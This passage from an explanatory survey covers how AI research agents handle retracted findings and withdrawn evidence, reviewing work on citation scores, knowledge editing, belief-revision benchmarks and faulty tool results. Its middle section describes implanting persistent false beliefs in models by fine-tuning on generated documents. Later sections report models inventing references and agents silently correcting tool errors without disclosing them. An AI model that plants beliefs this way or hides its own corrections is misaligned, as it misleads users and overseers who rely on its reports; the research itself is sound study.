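R_a = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, citations that support a claim)

The top of the fraction leaves out neutral mentions, such as a history of the retraction. The bottom counts only citations that support a claim, so an agent can't raise its score by adding irrelevant references. The "max" prevents division by zero when there are no such citations.

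Suppose the agent in the cancer-drug example writes a report with 20 supporting citations, three of them to retracted papers, and warns the reader about one of the three. The score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. It would be 1 if the agent warned about all three and 0.85 if it warned about none.

Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the biomedical literature would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. An average over ordinary questions is therefore not very informative, and the score is more useful on topics with many disputed or fraudulent papers. The score also doesn't reflect how much each citation matters. The two unflagged papers might be the only evidence that the compound works, or they might support a remark in the introduction. If the agent added 20 sound and relevant citations, its score would rise to 0.95 even though it still cited the same two papers.

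An agent can also score well for the wrong reasons. One that repeats a retracted finding from memory and cites nothing scores 1. If each answer in the stem-cell test counts as one supporting citation, even when the reference is invented, ChatGPT scores about 0.7, Grok 0.6 and DeepSeek 0.99. DeepSeek scores highest even though it made up most of its references. A test would have to combine the score with a check that the cited papers exist and support what the agent wrote.

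### Conclusions at one remove

The score counts only direct citations. If a report cites a review that pooled several trials, one of which was later retracted, the citation does not count against the agent because the review itself has not been retracted. Yet removing a retracted trial sometimes reverses a review's result. In the worked example, the score would detect a report that cites the false cell label (A1) but not one that cites only C2.

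Like the review, about 219,000 of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited at least one retracted paper, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). Some library software now checks an article's references for retractions, and the University of Stirling's *New: Articles Citing Retracted Research Now Flagged in LibrarySearch* announces a warning on any article that cites retracted work.

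An agent could use a warning that an article cites retracted work as a reason to look more closely, but not as a reason to drop the article. Journals later retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited exactly one retracted paper, which is about eight times the rate for papers that cited none but still very low. Warnings would also be extremely common if they covered articles that cite a paper citing retracted work. About 2% of the papers in the study cited retracted work, so an article with 40 references drawn at random from that literature would have a 57% chance of citing at least one such paper. An agent that reopened everything within two citations of a retraction would therefore reopen more than half of what it read.

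AI systems could also obscure where a claim came from, through what Chauhan calls "replication laundering". One system generates a claim, a second cites it as evidence, and the claim then appears to have been independently confirmed. Chauhan has no direct evidence that this has happened yet. But if the original claim came from a retracted paper, every later report could cite only papers in good standing and score 1.

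## Experiments that change a fact inside a model

When a model has learned a retracted finding in training, the finding is in its weights, and a notice on a journal's website does nothing to remove it. Knowledge editing tries to change such facts one at a time. An edit alters a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question, ideally without affecting unrelated answers. But one new fact usually requires others. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, and since 2023 they have tested how many of them an edited model makes. (Some researchers, among them Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the term for the unwanted damage that an edit does to other facts.)

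### How an edit works

Most editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French. To change "French" to "English", the most common methods first find the place in the network that has the most influence on the answer, often where the model processes the end of the subject's name. Let k be the list of numbers that reaches the weights W at that place, and m the output that would make the model answer "English". The method then looks for a change Δ to the weights that makes this total as small as possible, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*:

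Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ over the facts to change + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖ over a sample of other facts

The first sum pulls the edited facts towards their new answers. The second holds the other facts to the model's current answers, and λ sets the weight of this second sum. This is a form of minimal change, and the formula has no term for what follows from the new fact. If the sample included another fact that should also change, the formula would favor its old answer.

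### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the most widely used test of ripple effects. It has 4,000 edits by the paper's detailed count, although the abstract gives 5,000. Half are recent additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and half are invented changes to older facts. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average, all within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues worked out the correct answers using logical rules they wrote by hand, such as the rule that siblings have the same mother.

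The questions fall under six criteria. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
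| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The first four criteria detect missed updates. The last two detect changes to facts that should have stayed the same, which is the closest this test comes to measuring needless withdrawals.

Cohen and colleagues compared three editing methods. ROME makes a small change to the weights at one location, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to produce the edits. They tested the methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, counting only edits that had worked and questions about facts the model could already state correctly. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. The edits nearly always carried over to questions that used another name for the subject,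 but results on the other criteria varied widely. With ROME, one model scored 54% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because an edit to a popular subject affects more related facts.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asked the question, leaving the model itself unedited. It beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. With the much larger GPT-3, it averaged between 78% and 90% on the three groups of edits, but only 31% to 69% on logical generalisation. This is mildly encouraging for research agents, since they usually receive a correction as text.

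### Longer chains, and where an edit spreads

MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues also released in 2023, uses questions that take two to four steps to answer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the failure it is designed to detect. A model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is prime minister may name him correctly but fail to identify the prime minister's wife.

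Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of a fact records, for every weight in the model, how much a small change to that weight would raise or lower the probability of the answer. If two facts have similar gradients, they depend on similar weights, so an edit to one is likely to move the other. For facts x and y, each with a question q and an answer a, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

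GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

This similarity predicted fairly well which related answers an edit would improve, with a correlation as high as 0.85. Qin and colleagues stress that they showed correlation, not causation. A later measure, in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), improves on the correlation by 62% on average.

If this explanation is right, edits spread to facts that the model stores in a similar way, whether or not they follow logically from the edit. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The sentence and its negation had very similar gradients. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. In the worked example, an edit to the origin of the cells (A1) might therefore affect other statements about breast tumours, such as C5, more than the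 plan for the mice (C3), which doesn't mention the cells.

### Newer methods and models

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that models given targeted edits are still far better at reciting a new fact than at using it. Gao and colleagues edited Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to reflect realistic changes such as a company's new chief executive. After edits with ROME, MEMIT or a newer method, AlphaEdit, the model recalled 90% to 97% of the new facts, but it correctly answered only 3% to 4% of the multi-step questions that depended on one.

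Most of that failure seems to come from the editing methods, because other kinds of training did far better on the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions about the new facts raised the score on dependent questions to 87%. Gao and colleagues' method, which gives the model a background story and trains it on multi-step questions, reached 94%. On questions that combined two or three new facts, fine-tuning scored 37% and Gao and colleagues' method scored 72%. In all comparisons, the model answered without writing out its reasoning first.

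Liu and colleagues found a problem that is more basic and matters more for withdrawing an assumption. They tested nine editing methods on four datasets, and all nine failed on simple negations. A model edited to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is English also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Models still tended to answer "English" even after an edit stating that her mother tongue is *not* English. The edit seems to link the two names regardless of the words between them. Editing in "the cells do not come from a breast tumour" might then make the model more likely to say that they do.

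Some newer methods work out the consequences of an edit before changing the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both use logical rules to do this. Huang and colleagues first measured five existing methods on GPT-J, an older model. On average, the edits updated 63% of the related facts that should have changed and disrupted 65% of the known facts that should not have. Their method, tested on Llama 3 8B, scored 58% to 73% on three measures of how well edits spread to related facts, and 64% and 72% on two measures of how well other facts were preserved. The best earlier methods reached 49% to 69% on spread and 50% to 59% on preservation.

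In that second comparison, though, every method received a generated list of related facts and edited those too. The scores therefore measure how well an editor can write in consequences that something else has already worked out. That ability is useful, but it doesn't show how much a model infers for itself from one change.

An edited model may state the new fact and then return to the old one in the same answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, describe a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its output began with "Rome", continued with more about the tower, and then corrected the location to Paris. Li and colleagues tested edited models with direct questions and with questions designed to bring up the old answer. The models contradicted the new fact in this way on at least one of the two kinds of question in up to 47% of cases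 for one editing method and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit.

Li and colleagues also report a rate of 95.6% when they forced an *unedited* model to begin its answer with the false fact. This is weak support for their conclusion that isolated edits are inherently flawed, because one would expect an unedited model to contradict a false statement. More interestingly, the rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt included a story explaining the change, in which a diplomatic agreement led to the tower being dismantled and moved. Models seem to accept a new fact much more readily when the prompt explains how it came to be true.

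*CRANE* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, points out that standard tests miss errors in step-by-step reasoning because they check only the final answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt can also disrupt that reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared models' reasoning paths before and after a change, using 300 questions from MQuAKE. A model that kept its plan and swapped in the new fact would have scored close to 1.00 for similarity, but no method scored above 0.65.

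### Beliefs implanted by training on documents

In another group of studies, researchers give a model a false belief by training it on many invented documents that treat the belief as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true and had a model turn this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

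One of the facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied this belief, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentions cake temperature, but the belief is relevant to all of them. The trained models used their implanted beliefs in most such tasks, except when the belief was absurd. A false law of gravity changed one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt worked about as well on these tests, while AlphaEdit did poorly.

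Training can produce a belief that influences distant conclusions, and it can also produce one that is hard to dislodge. When Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, agreement with the false facts fell only slightly. Most beliefs also persisted through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, whereas models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave it up. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments).

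Slocum and colleagues count this persistence as success, because they want implanted beliefs to behave like real ones. The same persistence would be a serious problem for a research agent whose training included a false finding. The warning didn't say which belief was false, but the debates involved specific objections, and most of the beliefs survived those too. The prompt results are also worrying, because the old belief in an agent's weights might override a *true* correction in its prompt just as easily.

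The trained models weren't fully consistent either. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model can apparently reject an assumption when asked about it and still use it in its work.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt before it. The model then tended to believe whatever new fact appeared there. On simple questions, its belief rate for facts it had never seen in training rose from 0.09 before training to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. These beliefs were weaker under push-back than those from training on a single fact.

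An answer counted towards that rate only if the model used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model scored so low partly because, when it used a fact, it almost always cited the prompt. Citing the source is a failure if the aim is to make the model believe the fact, but a research agent should keep doing it. An agent that writes "according to the supplier's label, these are breast tumour cells" has recorded what its statement depends on, which it would not do by asserting the same thing as general knowledge.

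### Which further changes are correct

Every score so far assumes that someone knows which answers ought to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Even a simple change can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places. Hase and colleagues note that statements of the form "it is not the case that X" generally leave many possibilities open. When an assumption falls, the new information usually has this form.

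They list twelve problems in all. An isolated edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or context, so there is no basis for deciding how much to trust it or what else must be different. Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. If biologists classify a new species as a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much.

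Hase and colleagues responded by building an artificial world in which the right answers are known. They generated text in which some facts make others more likely; for example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They then trained a small language model on this text from scratch, and used a statistical model of the same text to calculate the exact probabilities a rational reasoner should hold after each edit. In one test, they changed where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new university but didn't update the occupation. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a second answer, the model got that answer right 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million parameters and hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better.

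Other researchers deal with the objection by specifying more of the changed world. Slocum and colleagues say that their detailed descriptions do this. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. The stories that Gao and Li and their colleagues attach to each fact also narrow down what else must be true. RippleEdits mostly avoids the problem by testing consequences that follow from fixed rules, such as family relationships.

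These answers are reasonable for someone designing a test, but they help less in research, where nobody supplies the missing description. When the DNA test shows that the cells don't come from a breast tumour, it may not show where they do come from, and the agent still has to decide what to believe about the compound. Despite the objection, the agent's task is well defined, because the agent can reopen C2 without knowing whether C2 is true. Identifying which conclusions to reopen takes much less knowledge than working out what should replace them.

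### New inferences and old reasons

Editing experiments test whether a model infers what follows from a new fact, not whether it withdraws a conclusion it had drawn from the old one. For example, before an edit to the club that Lionel Messi plays for, a model may have learned which country he lives in directly from its training text rather than inferring it from the club. In that case, if its answer about the country changes after the edit, the model has made a new inference without withdrawing an earlier one.

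Suppose developers could reliably edit A1 out of a model's weights. If the model works out C2 each time from what it knows about the cells and their growth, its answer might change. If it instead learned "the compound slows breast cancer" as a plain statement from a paper, it might keep repeating that. The two models could give identical answers until the edit, like Abe and Bob before they heard about the steel subsidy. The weights contain no explicit record of reasons, so developers couldn't look up which case applies or whether C2 also had support from a separate experiment.

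Training also doesn't obviously teach a model to revise its beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that the training text is fixed, so learning to predict it never requires a model to take in a new fact and adjust its other beliefs. They do find it hopeful that models sometimes learn during fine-tuning to rely more on sources that have proved informative.

The scoring also differs from what a research project needs. A typical edit replaces one answer with another, so RippleEdits counts "unknown" as an error. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after edits with ROME and found that the model had declined to answer in 45% of them. When the new fact was in the prompt instead, the model had declined in 71% of the wrong answers and repeated the old answer in only 11%. Declining is a mistake on a question about Prince's siblings, because the test supplies enough information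 to answer, but "unknown" would be about right for C2 after the DNA test. Some of the behaviour that lowers these scores may therefore be close to reopening a conclusion, but the test can't show whether a model declined because the old answer had lost its support or because the edit had merely confused it.

A closer experiment would implant A1, have the model reason its way to C2, train it on that reasoning, and then correct A1. The experimenters would also give some models independent evidence for C2, to count needless withdrawals of C2 as well as missed updates.

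## Experiments that withdraw or reverse evidence during a task

When an assumption falls in the middle of a project, a research agent has to revise its conclusions based on a message, an odd tool result or a corrected file, with no change to its weights. Researchers have built controlled versions of this situation, in which they know what changed and can work out which conclusions should change with it. Their tests range from short logic puzzles to real data on gene activity, and each fits within a single session.

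### An extra requirement or another route

An early test comes from Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, who adapted a task that Ruth Byrne had used to study human reasoning in 1989. In their worked item, the model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads one more sentence, in one of two versions:

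- She will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people take this as an extra requirement, so the expected answer becomes "she may or may not".
- She will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read. This is simply another reason to go, so the expected answer stays the same.

In the cell-line example, the open library is like learning that C2 also depends on where the cells came from, which nobody has checked. The textbooks are like a second experiment that independently supports C2.

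The Belief-R dataset has 1,074 items where the answer should change and 670 where it should not. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds of item. The best models scored about 50%. A model that never changed its answer would also score 50%, with 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second, and most of the smaller models did almost exactly this. Models that changed their answers more often tended to do worse on the items where the answer should not change. Prompting the models to reason step by step made little difference.

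These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the models had to say what *necessarily* follows. In classical logic, an added premise never removes a conclusion, so it follows in both versions that the woman will study late. The expected answers instead reflect how people ordinarily read the sentences. Five annotators labelled each item, and the team kept the roughly 65% on which at least four agreed. A model that stood by its answer about the library may therefore have been reasoning strictly. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are also long out of date.

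Later tests avoid the ambiguity by changing the premises. *ReviseQA*, by Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, adds or removes facts and rules at each turn of a conversation. Models often failed to keep their conclusions consistent. *DeltaLogic* (2026) first asks for a conclusion, then makes one small edit to the premises and asks again. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right 67% of the time before the edit and 47% after it. When its answer should have changed, it kept the old one 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini-instruct was right 95% of the time before the edit and 85% after it. The Qwen evaluation had only 30 episodes, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the accuracy of a model's first conclusions is a poor guide to how well it will revise them.

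### Several corrections in a row

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they changed more beliefs than they had to, and regularly gave up ones unrelated to the new information. AGM's basic postulates don't always forbid this, but a research agent needs to keep its unrelated beliefs.

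When the scenarios called for several revisions in a row, the models kept information that a later statement had withdrawn and also dropped beliefs that the statement did not affect. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as the revisions accumulated. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may not share the pattern, but it is still a reason to distrust tests that stop after one correction. An agent that handles each correction properly 95% of the time and never repairs its errors would have fully correct beliefs only 36% of the time after 20 corrections.

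A correction sometimes requires the agent to bring back a hypothesis it had ruled out. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, test this with BeliefTrack, in which a model lists the hypotheses that are still possible after every message. The hypotheses are rules about groups of three numbers in one setting and faults in a simple circuit in the other. A program calculates the correct list at each turn.

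Here is a small case built from three of the test's rules:

| Message | Numbers ascend | Product is positive | Sum is over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 fits the hidden rule | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 3, 8, 1 does not fit | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Correction: 3, 8, 1 does fit | Ruled out | Possible again | Possible again |

To get the last row right, the model has to give up its only remaining rule and restore two it had rejected. Doyle's truth maintenance system would do this automatically, but a language model has to work it out again from the conversation.

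The test separates failures to update after a correction from two other errors, which are changing the list when new evidence is redundant and being swayed by a remark that offers no evidence, such as a confident assertion that one of the rules is correct. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, failed to update in 60% of the cases with number rules and 63% of those with circuits. It changed its list after redundant evidence in 47% and 43% of cases, respectively, and irrelevant remarks misled it in 84% and 95%.

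Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong, so a 60% failure rate could mean that anywhere from 20% to 60% of individual runs failed. Larger models did better in a pilot with 135 number-rule cases that included irrelevant remarks, but they still made errors in 20% (GPT-5.2), 32% (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 47% (Qwen3.5-Plus) of cases.

Failures to update became more common as more turns separated the flawed evidence from its correction. This is a concern for long projects, where weeks may pass before anyone discovers a false assumption, although the result may apply less directly to an agent that rereads its notes.

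Explicit instructions hardly helped. Xu and colleagues wrote a prompt that gave the whole procedure, including the rule that a rejected hypothesis should be restored when the evidence against it no longer holds. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update in 69% of the number-rule cases, slightly more than before. Training worked much better. When the team rewarded the model for how much its list overlapped with the correct one, failures to update on number rules dropped to 8%. On circuits, which this version of the model had not been trained on, they dropped from 63% to 21%, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to handle number rules.

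### Withdrawing only what has lost support

The experiments on number rules and circuit faults each involve rival hypotheses about one question. A project has many conclusions and plans that depend on different assumptions. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests models on plans of this kind, with the dependencies stated explicitly.

The model receives a list of planned actions, the premises each one needs, and a series of events that change those premises. For each action, it must choose at every step from eight options, including going ahead, verifying, declining and withdrawing. Suppose action A needs premise p, action B needs either p or q, and action C needs neither. If only p falls, the model should withdraw A and leave B and C alone.

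Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did very badly, even though they were given every dependency link. In the largest set of scenarios, events blocked 372 actions. Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 17 of them, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none. Qwen2.5-3B also withdrew 21 actions it should have kept.

When the correct option was to withdraw an action, Qwen2.5-7B often chose to verify or decline it instead. Verifying an action is close to reopening it, so the model's low withdrawal count exaggerates the problem. It tried to carry out something forbidden in 31% to 50% of the scenarios, compared with 78% to 95% for the other two models. It wasn't exercising good judgement, though, because it also held back more of the actions that should have gone ahead. A limit on reply length may have caused some errors too, and Abouzahra tested no frontier models, which would probably do much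 better.

After training on 3,000 scenarios, Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 63% to 86% of the actions it should have, up from 3% to 5%. Abouzahra enriched the scenarios for one version of the model, partly with cases where an action still had a second source of support. That version withdrew none of 34 new actions of this kind, while a version trained without the enrichment needlessly withdrew 26 of them. With only one trained model of each sort, the comparison is only suggestive, but one would expect a model to learn to withdraw too much if it practises withdrawing actions and rarely sees a case where it shouldn't.

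### Taking back an answer without being told

In the experiments described so far, a message always announced the change, but an agent often has to notice for itself that something it wrote earlier is false. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied the simplest case, in which the model already knows enough to recognize the mistake.

A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", yet correctly answer "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind, put each one back into the conversation as the model's own, and let the model continue writing. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of them, Olmo2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. For questions about the children of celebrities, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. When a model did take an answer back, it was right to do so in 77% to 99% of cases.

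To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal state whether the model was treating an answer as true. The probe was better at predicting whether the model would take an answer back than whether the answer was correct. The models therefore seem to have treated their wrong answers as true when writing them, despite having the knowledge to refute them. This internal state also appears to have a causal effect on retractions. Pushing it towards "false" made the models take back over 70% of all their answers, right and wrong alike, while pushing it towards "true" made them take back almost none.

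An agent might therefore catch more of its mistakes by asking a fresh session specific factual questions than by rereading its own text. Sun and colleagues tested general reconsideration, which is less reliable. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves while they work, so their low rates don't apply to most of today's research agents.

### Wrong results from tools

Research agents get much of their evidence from tools such as search engines, databases and their own code. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) examines what happens when a tool returns a wrong result. The experimenters took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question by looking up several facts, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with working tools. They did this in 3,175 runs, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

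The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the experimenters judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, they answered correctly without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in only about 33% they answered correctly and acknowledged the error. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually did not notice one that was fluent and wrong. Of two models that are now old, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

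Silent recovery does no harm in a task that ends with a single answer, but in a research project, other conclusions may have used the same bad result. Suppose that in the cancer-drug example, a tool returns a concentration for the agent's stock solution of the compound that is ten times too high. The agent uses this figure to plan its cell experiment and to calculate a dose for the mice. Later it looks up the concentration again, gets the right figure, and silently corrects the cell experiment. C1 is now sound, but the mouse dose is still wrong by a factor of ten. If the agent had written "the first concentration was wrong", anyone could have searched for what else depended on it. Without such a note, the project record contains two different figures and no indication of which is correct.

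Some of the silent runs may not have been recoveries. The questions came from HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia, so the model may have already known the answer and never relied on the bad result. The experimenters required the replaced result to be important to the original run, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether models noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 tasks with simulated software, such as a travel-booking system, and in most trials one tool call failed or returned a false value. The false values looked normal, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list missing one item. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a false value. They also reported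 a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, partly because the software produces some errors of its own, so they probably detected well under 58.8% of the false values.

Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same three families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often. An instruction to check every tool result did not change how often the models noticed faults. As with BeliefTrack, general advice in the prompt seems to do little.

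An agent that obtains the correct value may still lose it. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents on this kind of quiet error, includes a case in which the agent called the faulty tool again, received the correct result, and then replaced it with something else in its later reasoning. One case can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a test has to follow the corrected value through to the conclusion.

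### Research data with the evidence removed or reversed

The experiments closest to research use real datasets. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took questions from BAISBench, a test for AI scientists based on published single-cell studies, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. An agent receives the data and a multiple-choice question, writes and runs its own analysis, and picks an answer.

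Of the 193 questions, Zhang and Li found 22 that one simple statistic could settle. They dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18. For each question they then made three new versions of the data:

- In the intact version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The evidence is the same, so the answer should be too.
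- In the withdrawn version, they removed what the answer depends on, for example by deleting a gene or a comparison group. The data no longer settle the question.
- In the reversed version, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They chose the statistic for each question in advance and recalculated it on every edited file to confirm the edit had worked. They also had to remove traces of the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file.

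One question was which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in samples of human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Five agents worked on the question three times each and a sixth worked on it once, for a total of 16 sets of runs.

| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Agents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
| Intact | Order shuffled, labels renamed | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 |
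| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | PECAM1 in all 16; three said the data could not decide |
| Reversed | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 in five, PECAM1 in 11 |

After the deletion, one agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, remarked that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. The agent could choose PECAM1 without measuring it because the other options are well-known markers of other cell types.

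To measure how often a correct answer depends on the data, they define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let a(O), a(W) and a(R) be the agent's answers with the original, withdrawn and reversed data. Let k be the correct answer for the original data and k′ the answer that the reversed data support. Then:

EGA = Pr[ a(O) = k and ( a(W) ≠ a(O) or the agent says that W cannot decide the question ) and a(R) = k′ ]

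An agent gets credit under EGA only if it answers correctly, responds when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it reverses. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 sets of runs meet the first condition. Only three meet the second, and those three also meet the third. Ordinary accuracy on this question is therefore 100%, but EGA is 3/16, or 19%.

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models running in Claude Code averaged 95% accuracy. They answered 83% correctly with no data. Their EGA was 41%.

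| Agent (all figures in %) | Correct | Correct without data | Said withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni, using Sonnet 5 | 100 | – | 28 | 67 | 39 |

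Chance can't explain the gap between accuracy and EGA. With the intact version, the Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run on the original data. Many failures came at the last step. Even when a Claude model said the withdrawn data couldn't decide the question, it still gave the original answer 84% of the time.

Agents kept the old answer after the data were withdrawn partly because the multiple-choice format made them pick something. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose the old answer less than half as often on withdrawn data and did no worse on the original data. An agent writing a report could freely say "unknown", so the results without that option probably overstate how badly agents would handle lost evidence in practice.

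Following reversed data isn't always right. A biologist who saw PAX7 active in endothelial cells and PECAM1 silent would suspect that someone had mixed up the gene labels, which is what had happened. The biologist would keep PECAM1 and report the problem, and would score zero on EGA. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, since either the textbook or the file could be wrong. But legitimate suspicion explains only some of the failures. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed only 67% of the reversals that would look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types.

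### When the model already knows the answer

The agents with the highest accuracy tended to have the lowest EGA, though with six agents this could be chance. Haiku, the least accurate, had the highest EGA by a wide margin. Some of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say that something is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

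A possible explanation is that stronger models know more biology and rely on that knowledge over the data. Zhang and Li tested this on ten questions about genes by replacing every gene name with a meaningless code, in the data as well as in the question. The evidence was still all there, but a model could no longer recall what PECAM1 does. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%. So the agents could analyse the data perfectly well, and what they already knew had been getting in the way. (The codes also hide other clues that names provide, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.)

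Tests on four synthetic genetics problems gave similar results. A program generated the data, so nobody could know the answers in advance. In one problem, Zhang and Li swapped the patients and the healthy controls, which reversed the sign of the correct effect. Across the four problems, the agents' answers changed as they should about as often as two runs on the same data agreed. The answers were usually wrong, but this was because the agents analyzed the data poorly, not because they failed to respond to the changes.

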